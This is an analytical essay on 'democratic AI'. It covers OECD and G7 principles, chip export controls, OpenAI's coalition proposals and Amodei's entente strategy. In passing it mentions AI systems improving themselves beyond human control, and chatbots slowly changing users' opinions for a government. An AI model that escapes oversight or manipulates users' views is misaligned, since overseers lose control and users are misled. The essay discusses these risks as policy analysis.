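# Democratic AI: should AI embody democratic values and stay under a coalition of democracies?

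## Three meanings of "democratic AI" and where they came from

Politicians, officials and company executives use "democratic AI" to describe artificial intelligence that serves democracy, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that AI systems should follow democratic norms, such as treating people equally and respecting free expression. Others mean that democratic countries should hold the most capable systems and keep them from authoritarian rivals, above all China. A smaller group means that ordinary people should help decide how the systems behave. The phrase circulated in diplomatic and defence documents from about 2019 and became central to AI politics when the heads of leading American AI companies took it up. In 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in an op-ed for a coalition led by the United States, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy", under which democracies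 would gain a lead in AI and offer its benefits to states that join them.

People disagree about whether "democratic values" names a standard for AI that people everywhere could accept or what one country wants, put in general terms. Here the phrase means free elections, free expression, equal rights and the rule of law, except where a government or organisation gives its own list. Several have, and their lists tend to leave out elections.

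### How a model comes to have values

Researchers use "alignment" for the work of making an AI system do what somebody intends, but the term doesn't specify whose intentions. An alignment target is the person, group or set of values that a developer means a system to serve. It could be the user, the company that sells the product, a country's law, or principles such as human rights. The choice of target matters when these conflict. If a user asks a chatbot to help organise a protest that the local government has banned, a system aligned to the user would help, while one aligned to local law would decline. A system aligned to a principle of free assembly would help and perhaps warn the user about the ban.

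Developers give a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, its values in stages. They first adjust billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model can predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Few developers try to instil values at this stage, but the choice of text still matters, because a model trained mostly on English picks up the assumptions of people who write in English. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a propagandist's.

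Training on human feedback narrows this down. The developer pays people, usually called raters, to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. It then fits a second model that gives every answer a score r, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the fitted scores differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and training pushes the chatbot towards A for every user, including those who would have preferred B. The single score doesn't record who disagreed or why. A developer that hires its raters in one country, or gives them instructions that reflect one country's views, can therefore shift the alignment target without announcing one.

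Many developers now publish a behaviour specification, a document describing how they intend their model to act. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. Staff can use the document to instruct raters, write sample answers, or have another AI model grade answers against it. Outsiders can object to a particular sentence in a published specification, which they cannot do with a set of rater choices, though the model may not behave as written.

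The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and a company can rewrite it in minutes. A government agency that buys access to a model can often write its own system prompt. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, outsiders can also retrain it. The alignment target may therefore change after the original developer has finished, and products built on the same model may reflect different people's values.

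### Content, control and procedure

"Democratic AI" has three meanings. The content sense concerns how the system behaves. For example, a chatbot is democratic in this sense if it helps an opposition campaigner draft a leaflet as readily as it helps the governing party's campaigner. The control sense concerns which states hold the technology. A government pursues democratic AI in this sense when it lets its companies sell advanced chips to allies but blocks sales to a dictatorship, regardless of what the chips are used for. The procedure sense concerns who sets the rules. For example, a developer might convene a few hundred randomly chosen citizens and commit to following their decision on how its model should handle political questions.

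An AI system can be democratic in one of these senses but not the others. Suppose a company in a democracy builds a chatbot on locally owned chips, and the chatbot repeats its government's account of a war whenever a user asks about it. A democratic state controls the system, but its content is not democratic, because it leaves out dissenting accounts, and nobody asked the public. Or suppose a researcher in Oslo retrains a Chinese company's open-weight model until it discusses the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as fully as it discusses the crimes of Western governments. Its content may be admirable, but its original developer still answers to the Chinese government and decides whether there will be a next version. Democratic procedure can also produce undemocratic content, since a properly run public vote might instruct an assistant to refuse help to an unpopular religious minority.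 Someone who favours public input could reasonably reply that a vote against equal rights is not democratic, but they would then be conceding that some content has to be fixed in advance, and that somebody has to write it.

Advocates of a coalition of democracies, meaning a US-led group of states that would share AI and its supply chain and deny them to rivals, usually want democracies to control AI so that it reflects democratic values. They reason that governments influence the AI that companies on their territory build, and that democratic governments are less likely to use AI for repression because they answer to voters and courts. They conclude that keeping the strongest systems in democratic hands is the most practical way to keep those systems compatible with democratic values. The weakest step is the claim about accountability, which holds only as long as voters and courts actually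 restrain the government's use of AI. That accountability also offers much less to a user in Kenya or Indonesia, who has no vote in the country that controls the model.

### The phrase before 2024

The content sense came first in international agreements. Its main source is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. Six countries outside the organisation joined its 36 members, according to The Japan Times (2019). Under principle 1.2, the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The governments came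 closest to the procedure sense in the preamble, where they wrote that a "whole-of-society public debate" on AI was necessary, though a debate gives the public no power over any rule.

A month later the G20 (2019) supported a text drawn from the OECD's. It kept "democratic values" and spelled out what the rule of law, human rights and democratic values include: freedom, dignity and autonomy, privacy, non-discrimination and equality, diversity, fairness, social justice and labour rights. China and Russia belong to the G20 and had not signed the OECD principles, so this is early but thin evidence that governments that are not democracies could accept the wording. The text was not binding, and the G20 supported the principles but only "takes note" of the accompanying policy recommendations. The list also leaves out elections, so a government that holds no free elections could accept it without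 conceding anything about its own political system. When the OECD revised its principles in 2024, it added a passage on disinformation that protects freedom of expression, but it still did not include elections in its list.

Meanwhile, American defence officials were using similar language about specifically American values. In a 2018 strategy, the Department of Defense set out to lead in developing and using AI "in accordance with the law and our values". Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), set up to bring AI into military use, promised "solutions that are aligned with America's laws and values". *Artificial Intelligence and work* (Deranty and Corbin, 2022), a review of social-science research, quotes that promise and infers that the ethics built into US-led AI will be American ethics. It adds that words such as "autonomy" and "justice" may mean different things in Silicon Valley,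 in Beijing and in European laboratories.

The same centre's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, also spoke for democracies in general. In the JAIC's *Leading in AI Standards*, a blog post of May 2020, he said that he and his allies wanted the rules of the digital age to reflect "the values and interests of free and democratic societies". When he left the post in June, he wrote in a piece published by the JAIC of transforming the department in accordance with "our core democratic values". These are content claims, since they concern how the military should build and use AI. But Shanahan mentioned interests as well as values. A principle of equal treatment could in theory bind every country, while the interests of free societies are by definition those of only some countries. Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s JAIC Says It’s Prioritizing Ethics In Its AI-Driven Pursuits* (2020) described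 a department that wanted democratic values in its AI, although laws did not yet govern all of the centre's work. Nand Mulchandani, then acting director, answered that the centre was operating within the department's existing laws.

The control sense took full form in the March 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called the contest with China "also a values competition", pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance, and said that "the AI future can be democratic" if the United States worked with fellow democracies. The NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* proposed an Emerging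 Technology Coalition of like-minded states, which would agree standards that support democratic values, do research together, counter censorship, and offer other countries an alternative to Chinese digital infrastructure. Members would also coordinate export controls (government limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or models abroad) and screen investments.

That plan covers both content and control, and the commissioners did not assume that securing control would also secure the right content. They warned of "democratic backsliding" in states whose governments might use digital tools against liberal values. For the United States, they recommended impact assessments, audits, and ways for people to challenge government decisions made with AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) thought these measures could later extend to private companies. The alliance idea spread quickly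 in Washington. In *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022), the Atlantic Council, a think tank, urged democracies to invest jointly so that the "free world" would prevail in the race for advanced technologies.

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies plus the European Union, returned mainly to content. Chatbots had become a mass product a few months earlier, and at Hiroshima in May the leaders launched a process to agree on rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. The G7 (2023) communiqué lists "our shared democratic values" for the digital economy: fairness, accountability, transparency, safety, privacy, protection from online abuse, human rights and fundamental freedoms. In October the leaders endorsed the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, under which developers should not build or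 deploy advanced AI in a way that "undermines democratic values". The accompanying G7 (2023) statement also promised consultation with developing and emerging economies. The G7 still used the language of control as well. In September its digital ministers wrote of their shared democratic "values and interests", the same pairing that Shanahan had used.

The Hiroshima principles set out eleven actions for developers, including testing for risks, securing model weights, reporting incidents and labelling AI-made content. None concerns what a model should tell a voter who asks about an election, or which country's view of a disputed border it should give. Diplomats had written "democratic values" as a duty on the people who make and use AI. Once a chatbot could answer political questions from hundreds of millions of people, the phrase had to cover its answers too, but the official texts gave little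 guidance on those. The procedure sense received its first substantial company funding in the same year, when OpenAI offered grants for experiments in public input on AI rules.

### Chips and the power to exclude

A coalition can deny AI to rivals only if some part of AI is hard to get. Chips are a better candidate than ideas, which researchers publish and carry from one employer to the next, or data, which anyone can copy. To train a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, a developer runs tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Each company's government can forbid its sales. The United States can restrict the most sales, since it claims authority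 over chips that foreign factories make with American tools and software. From October 2022 it used that authority to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

The bottleneck also threatens the states that benefit from it. Schmidt and Work warned in 2021 that the vast majority of cutting-edge chips came from a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, and asked for perhaps $35 billion to revive American production. They also worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs, so they proposed spending $40 billion to "expand and democratize" federal research. "Democratize" there means giving more American researchers access to computing power and data. This usage is common, but it doesn't directly concern how a model behaves or who writes its rules.

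Chip controls are strongest while a model is being trained. Once a developer releases a model's weights, a government cannot recall them, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A company that cannot buy chips may still rent them in another country, use stocks it bought earlier, or find ways to train with fewer. Schmidt and Work were aware of the problem, and described AI as often open-source and "diffusing rapidly". Chip controls can slow a rival and raise its costs, but whether they can preserve a lead depends on how large the lead was to begin with. Schmidt and Work were less confident about the size of that lead than later talk of democratic leadership might suggest. They called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications", and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They wrote before ChatGPT and the chip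 restrictions, so their judgement cannot be used to measure the gap in late 2026, but it does show that the coalition plan began as a response to a rival that its sponsors already thought was close to level.

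## OpenAI's case for a US-led coalition

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for a US-led coalition in a Washington Post (2024) op-ed on 25 July. He started from the claim that the United States was ahead, whereas Schmidt and Work had described China as almost level three years earlier. The same day, he told Axios (2024) that the "small 'd' democratic" world needed to win, meaning democracies in general and not the Democratic Party.

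### The op-ed as an argument

Altman asked who would control the future of AI and offered two answers. In the first, the United States and its allies develop AI that spreads its benefits and gives people access to it. In the second, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use AI to entrench and extend their power. Altman wrote that "there is no third option". He wrote that in the second future authoritarian regimes would keep AI's medical, scientific and educational benefits to themselves, make companies hand over user data, spy on their own citizens in new ways and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. Because he considered the American lead "far from guaranteed", he argued that the United States should lead a coalition of like-minded countries and that Washington should help American companies keep their lead.

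The conclusion depends on three premises: one of these two camps will lead, an authoritarian lead would be far worse, and an American lead would spread the benefits. Altman argued for the second premise but only asserted the first. In support of the third, he said democratic AI was ahead because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to innovate. That may be true, but it doesn't show that those companies will share what they build, or on what terms.

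He then listed four things to get right, starting with security. American companies, with government help, would build defences against hackers who might steal model weights or training data. This serves the goal of keeping a lead, because a thief who copies the weights gets a finished model without buying the chips that trained it. It would also give OpenAI public help in guarding its most valuable property. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quoted the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who found it ironic that Altman feared hackers taking training data from OpenAI while ignoring the complaint that OpenAI had taken it from the people who created it.

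The second was infrastructure. Altman argued that early investment in broadband cables had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution, and he wanted policymakers to work with companies to build "significantly larger quantities" of data centres and power plants. He also wanted investment in training engineers and researchers. Computing power is one of OpenAI's largest costs, so public money, guarantees or faster permits would help it directly.

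The third, commercial diplomacy, meant clear American rules on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips, training data and code companies could place in data centres abroad and which had to stay in the US. These rules would give OpenAI predictable permission to build and sell overseas. Altman also wanted developers in coalition countries to have ready access to open-source models, and here he made his main claim about content, that leadership in AI involves "exporting the values that the technology upholds". Unlike a chip or a power plant, a model can have something like a view on free speech, depending on who trains it and who writes its system prompt. Altman didn't say which values a partner country's version would have to keep.

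Finally, Altman wanted new institutions to set global norms, with a focus on safety and a role for poorer countries. He mentioned two models, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. The US government set up ICANN in 1998, and it later became an independent nonprofit. A third model would link national AI safety institutes and add an investment fund for countries that committed to "democratic AI protocols". Washington would have to provide diplomacy and money and, if it followed the ICANN example, eventually give up control. OpenAI would get common rules across its markets, written while American companies led. Altman also said the work would require continuing dialogue with China, which is hard to reconcile with a choice between only two futures.

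Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to present AI as a "national champion" that deserved subsidy, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* judged that his proposed steps favoured American firms and OpenAI in particular. The benefit to OpenAI doesn't make the proposal wrong. OpenAI's later requests to other countries are better evidence of what it meant by a democratic coalition.

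### What a partner country has to do

OpenAI first defined "democratic AI" at length in January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. *AI in America* (2025), which the company calls its Economic Blueprint, bases democratic AI on three values that it says the United States "has always stood for": a free market with fair competition; freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, so long as they follow common-sense safety standards; and preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. The list omits elections, equal rights and independent courts. Applied strictly, the third item would forbid mass surveillance by an elected government as well as by a dictator, but OpenAI did not propose anyone to apply it.

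OpenAI suggested a "Compact for AI" among US allies and partners that would ease access to capital and supply chains. Members would have to accept "some common security standards". The US government would let companies share frontier models with allies and partners but would restrict exports to "adversary nations". Neither proposal requires partners to be democracies. Much of the rest concerned domestic policy, including federal guarantees for AI infrastructure and protection from state regulation for companies that worked with federal testers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Star-Spangled AI* that OpenAI had pivoted after the 2024 election. It pointed out that two years earlier the company had been stressing the risks of frontier models and the need for government oversight.

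In March 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, submitted the company's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) borrowed two terms from business planning, defining the "total addressable market" for American AI as the whole world apart from China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" market as the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails". He argued that American policy should help as many of those countries as possible commit to doing so. To sort countries, he adapted the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule, an export regulation issued in the last days of the Biden administration.

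Countries in Lehane's top tier would commit to democratic AI principles by using AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", and would be unlikely to pass American chips to countries outside the tier. The middle tier would be only for countries with a history of letting controlled chips or American intellectual property reach China or its partners. China, countries aligned with it and any country under a US arms embargo would be in the bottom tier and have no access to "democratic AI systems".

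Under this scheme, a monarchy that has never held a national election could enter the top tier beside Canada if it signed the principles, had no record of diverting chips, and was neither aligned with China nor under embargo. If it met the other conditions but refused to sign, it would fit none of the tiers. Lehane came closest to a test of how a government treats people in his list of possible security rules for data centres, where he suggested banning their use for military or intelligence missions by bottom-tier countries "or human rights violators". That rule would cover only what happens inside the data centre, and he didn't say who would decide which governments were violators.

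Lehane also opposed some measures that elected legislators had written or debated. He counted 781 AI-related bills in American state legislatures and wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier model security for companies that joined a voluntary federal scheme. He objected to the European Union's copyright rules, which let rights holders refuse to have their work mined, and urged Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms. He argued that such laws burden American companies far more than Chinese ones, and so help a government that voters cannot remove. This disadvantage is real, though its size is an empirical question. But if it is reason enough to override an elected parliament, "democratic AI" refers to who wins the competition and has little to do with who makes the rules.

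In May 2025, OpenAI acted on these proposals by announcing OpenAI for Countries, an extension of Stargate, its $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States (OpenAI, 2025). The company aimed for ten national or regional projects in a first phase. Partner countries would get help building data centres on their own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a start-up fund financed by both sides. In return, they would invest in the wider Stargate project and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would coordinate each deal with the US government. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), expansion abroad would be one key to making OpenAI's enormous investments pay off.

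OpenAI offered these partnerships to countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails". A month later, in OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a paper aimed partly at European governments, Lehane compared the plan to the "financial rails" that the United States and Europe had built for the world, spreading democratic values in the process. Such rails are useful both commercially and politically, because once a country's hospitals and schools depend on one supplier's system, changing it is slow and expensive, which gives the supplier some power over them. Western governments used that kind of power in 2022, when they cut several Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network. In a security note for the programme, OpenAI described its purpose as a broad coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and said that nobody would gain access to its models and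 systems without its direct approval. The host country would therefore have the building and the data, but OpenAI would control access to its models, the most sensitive part.

In the May announcement, OpenAI called respect for democratic processes and human rights "critical" but did not make either a condition of joining. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI be 'democratic'?* (2025) found it unclear what the label "democratic" meant. Within weeks of the announcement, OpenAI agreed to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers do not face competitive elections.

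One reasonable defence of this openness is that a coalition of only democracies would turn away many governments that want AI, and some of them would buy it from China. OpenAI also argued in the Blueprint that wider use of American AI would increase prosperity and, with it, appreciation for democratic values, so admitting an autocracy might liberalise its politics. That claim needs evidence, and OpenAI gave none there. In any case, Altman had called in 2024 for a coalition of "like-minded" countries, which did not commit him to admitting only democracies.

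### From coalition to forum

By mid-2026 OpenAI was also applying "democratic" to the governance of its own industry. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, said that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules for AI. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. This brings the company nearer to the procedure sense of democratic AI, with elected representatives in place of direct public input. But the centre could only recommend safeguards, not block a release, and a company could go ahead without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. OpenAI also kept the control sense, asking for stronger export controls and describing the American lead in computing power as a "frontier safety strategy".

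OpenAI's position on China had shifted further. In May, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a US-led global governance body with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). On 1 July, after AI executives had met leaders at the G7 summit, Altman proposed a similar idea in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) described a body of government representatives and independent experts that would set standards, assess risks, restrain unsafe racing between companies and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". A dictatorship could meet that condition, and unless China could, the forum would do little about the most dangerous rivalry, between the US and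 China. Altman argued that no single country should dominate AI, but he wanted the US to lead the body governing it.

OpenAI kept its older contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, still wanted a "US-led democratic AI stack" (the layers of technology from chips to applications) so that "the good guys" would have the tools to defend themselves. In the same month, The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* described the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI as central to Altman's position, and contrasted his wish to spread American AI with Amodei's wish to withhold chips from China.

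In September, OpenAI told Washington that the United States could lead now and shape the global framework, or watch a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" develop around it, according to a company post quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). The alternative to American leadership was now disorder, rather than the dictatorship described in the 2024 op-ed. The post also raised a danger that the op-ed had not mentioned, that AI systems might improve themselves beyond human control, in which case neither camp would win.

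Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that AI would not be democratic if "labs in San Francisco alone" made the most important decisions (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). At the same meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and preferred that governments build their own expertise and share best practices. He did not necessarily reject Altman's plan, since a forum that sets standards need not be a regulator. But the plan makes access to the technology conditional on following rules, and needs the United States to enforce this. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Washington was meanwhile making tentative approaches to China, including over a possible hotline.

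### Whether there is a third option

Each of Altman's two futures combines a claim about who leads in AI with a claim about what the leader does, but other combinations are possible. An American-led coalition could keep its best models for its own members, and a company under an authoritarian government could give its models away. The second has already happened. Lehane told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was both state-controlled and "freely available", whereas the op-ed had predicted that authoritarian regimes would keep AI's benefits to themselves. Lehane argued in the same submission that DeepSeek's users gave up privacy and security, since Chinese law could compel the company to hand over their data. That is a good reason to avoid the company's own app, but it applies much less to someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own computer.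 Such a user would still face Lehane's other worry, that Beijing could make DeepSeek manipulate its models.

Open-weight models create a different problem for the op-ed, since no government can recall them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, accepted that models from around the world, open ones included, "will increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available". If he is right, a coalition can stay ahead only in the newest capabilities and has to plan for everyone, including dictators, to have the rest later. That lead may still be very valuable. A few months' head start in finding software flaws, for instance, would let defenders repair them before attackers had the same tools. But it is much less than control of "the future of AI", and the coalition would have to regain it with each new generation of models.

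The world could also divide into several blocs. Europe might run its own models under its own law, India might do the same, and a country such as Brazil might buy from all of them. Lehane's 2025 plan assumes that something like this is possible. He wanted the United States to coordinate global bans on Chinese-aligned infrastructure such as Huawei's chips, and the bans would be unnecessary if countries could not combine technology from different blocs. OpenAI's September 2026 post went further and described a fragmented system as the likely result of American inaction. The company may be right that fragmentation would be worse than American leadership, but it would still be a third option.

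The op-ed had already raised shared international control by referring to the IAEA. SiliconANGLE pointed out that the agency worked even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, but that AI is harder because inspectors can examine an enrichment plant, while outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model inside a data centre. A government that suspected its rival of training in secret would have a reason to do the same. This is a strong objection to relying on shared control soon, but it doesn't make shared control impossible, and OpenAI now proposes a version of it.

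The best defence of Altman is that he was talking about who will lead over the next few years, when the important decisions will be made. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Europe, India and Brazil may build services of their own, but mostly with chips and models from one of those two countries, so they would still have to choose between them. Open-weight models don't remove this dependence, because the developer at the frontier decides whether to release one. A US-led coalition could also be a route to shared control, because the country in the lead has the most to offer others in exchange for accepting rules. Lehane made this argument in May 2026, when he said that the United States could use its lead to create a global governance mechanism.

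This argument is stronger than the one in the op-ed, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It gives the United States a reason to stay ahead of China and to bargain while it is ahead. It doesn't show that what the United States and its partners build will be democratic, which depends on how they use it and who can hold them to account. The nuclear precedent only partly supports the argument. The Soviet Union had already had the bomb for eight years when the IAEA was founded in 1957, so the agency owed more to the rivals' common interest in stopping the spread of weapons than to one side's dominance. A country that plans to trade its lead for shared rules also has to decide when the lead is large enough to trade. Altman and Lehane have proposed several bodies that might receive control, but they haven't said when Washington should begin to hand it over.

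## Amodei's case for a lead held by democracies

Dario Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which now competes with it. Like Altman, he thinks democracies should lead in AI, but he has explained much more fully why a lead would matter, how democracies could get one and what they should do with it. He did so in three essays, published in October 2024, January 2026 and June 2026, and his position changed across them.

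All three concern what Amodei calls "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work by itself for days or weeks using a computer, and runs as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person. In January 2026 he thought such a system might be only one or two years away, though it could take much longer. His argument has five premises:

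1. Powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic power, and a country that falls a few years behind may be unable to defend itself.
2. Powerful AI can make a dictatorship permanent.
3. Democracies can gain a lead by controlling the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them.
4. They can offer the benefits of that lead to other countries in return for political support.
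5. People can trust democratic governments with the lead, provided that laws and independent bodies limit how those governments use AI.

He concludes that democracies should build powerful AI first and keep their rivals from building it for as long as they can.

The first four premises are empirical. The two about what powerful AI would do can't be tested directly, because the technology doesn't exist yet. The claim about chips is the easiest to check, because the United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. The claim about trading benefits for support is a prediction about how governments would behave, and history offers only loose comparisons. The premise about trust is partly empirical, since it depends on whether courts and legislatures would restrain a government that has powerful AI, and partly a judgement about whose trust matters. An American might be satisfied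 if Congress could stop the president from misusing AI, but an Indonesian, who does not elect Congress, might want a different assurance. Amodei also assumes that a permanent dictatorship would be among the worst things that could happen. Someone can agree with him and still reject the plan, for example because they doubt that the chip controls will work.

### Why a lead might decide so much

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei illustrated the power at stake by imagining a "virtual country of 100 million geniuses". Its owner could assign 10 million of them each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. He thought a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The Trump administration made a similar claim in its National Security Strategy, writing that AI "will decide the future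 of military power", according to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. CSIS, a think tank, asked whether restraint might serve the United States better than an arms race.

A dictator needs soldiers, police officers and censors to carry out orders, and some of them refuse when the orders are cruel enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei worried that AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and AI could read a whole country's messages and list the people who disagreed with the government, including those who had never said so openly. Chatbots could gradually change the opinions of people who had used them for years.

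Amodei was not confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country that used AI to conquer others, because he thought powerful AI might be able to find nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country could also lose its independence gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, without any single moment that would justify a nuclear response. Better defences might help, but he expected them to require AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Even if several countries had equally powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each government could still use its AI to repress its own people.

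To prevent conquest, democracies need AI about as good as their rivals', and a small lead would give them a margin of safety. But a lead doesn't help people repressed inside China unless democracies use it to put pressure on the Chinese government. Amodei accepts this, and in January he wanted democracies to be able to contain autocracies, limit their abuses and help intelligence services "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. So the fear of permanent dictatorship, if it covers existing dictatorships, justifies a much more ambitious policy than self-defence.

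He also changed his mind about how much a lead might grow. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he said that AI would probably help to build better AI, but less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence limit progress. By January 2026 he was warning of a "runaway advantage", in which the leading country uses each generation of AI to design the next and becomes difficult to catch, partly because AI was by then writing much of Anthropic's code. His earlier view implies that a lead is useful but temporary, while his later view implies that even a short lead at the critical moment could last, which makes it much more important to be first and much more frightening for whoever is second.

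### The entente strategy, step by step

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei saw "no strong reason" to believe AI would favour democracy by itself. He expected it to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but noted that it could help both sides in a conflict and that better propaganda and surveillance would benefit dictators. He thought democracies would have to fight for a good outcome, and his "current guess" at the best way was an "entente strategy".

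The coalition would first secure its supply chain, so that an enemy could not cut it off from chips, and would scale quickly by building bigger data centres and training bigger models. Meanwhile, it would work on "blocking or delaying" its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. Delay is a more modest aim than denial, and Amodei wrote that the resulting advantage might be "just a temporary one". Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica*, a hostile account of an American-led supply-chain pact, traces the pact to this passage but misquotes it as "blocking or denying".

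The coalition would then use its advantage as both a stick, "robust military superiority", and a carrot, a share in the benefits of powerful AI. It would offer these benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Each country that accepted would leave the coalition's rivals more isolated. Eventually the rivals would be better off if they also stopped competing with the democracies, because they would receive the benefits and avoid a war against a stronger opponent.

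AI's benefits give countries a reason to join the coalition only if it can withhold them from those that refuse, which is awkward for the most valuable benefits. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poor countries, and he hoped that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest within five to ten years. Suppose the coalition has a cheap malaria vaccine and a country with a lot of malaria refuses to join. If the coalition sends the vaccine anyway, it gives up its leverage, and if it doesn't, children die because their government refused. The coalition could avoid this by giving medicines to everyone and trading only chips, model access and military protection, but Amodei didn't make that distinction in 2024.

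Amodei called the offer "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. The programme shows that a leading power can win friends by sharing something they couldn't easily build, but can struggle to control how they use it. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using American heavy water. Recipients didn't have to be democracies, and they included Iran under the shah. AI might be even harder to share safely, because the same model can help a hospital design a drug and a ministry identify dissidents. The parallel works better if the coalition shares drugs and not the model that designed them.

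If everything went well, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies stay as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed. Francis Fukuyama had argued around that time that liberal democracy had won the contest between political systems. Amodei admitted that it hadn't, and that American policymakers had been wrong to expect trade to liberalise China. He thought AI might succeed where trade had failed because democracies could use it to "win the information war". They could offer news and AI services that autocracies couldn't block. One such service could give every dissident with a phone an adviser as good as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

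This hope makes the bargain harder to strike. The coalition would be asking China's leaders to stop competing in return for prosperity and safety, while giving Chinese citizens tools to remove those leaders. Leaders might give up some military ambition for growth, but they are much less likely to give up their own positions. They would have a reason to refuse the offer, try to build their own AI and wait, particularly if they thought the coalition's lead was temporary.

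### Aschenbrenner, RAND and the missing paper

In note 26 of his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, and that the paper would set out roughly the plan he described. RAND does not seem to have published a paper with that title. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark attributed the term to Amodei and RAND and argued that the plan would damage American security.

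The closest published work is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which appeared two months after Amodei's essay. In it, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Its four authors included Jason Matheny, RAND's president, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI. That doesn't make it the missing paper, and RAND has no single position on the subject. In April 2026, RAND published Frelinger and Mueller (2026), *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which warned that an all-out race would endanger the United States. Such a race would be driven by the belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

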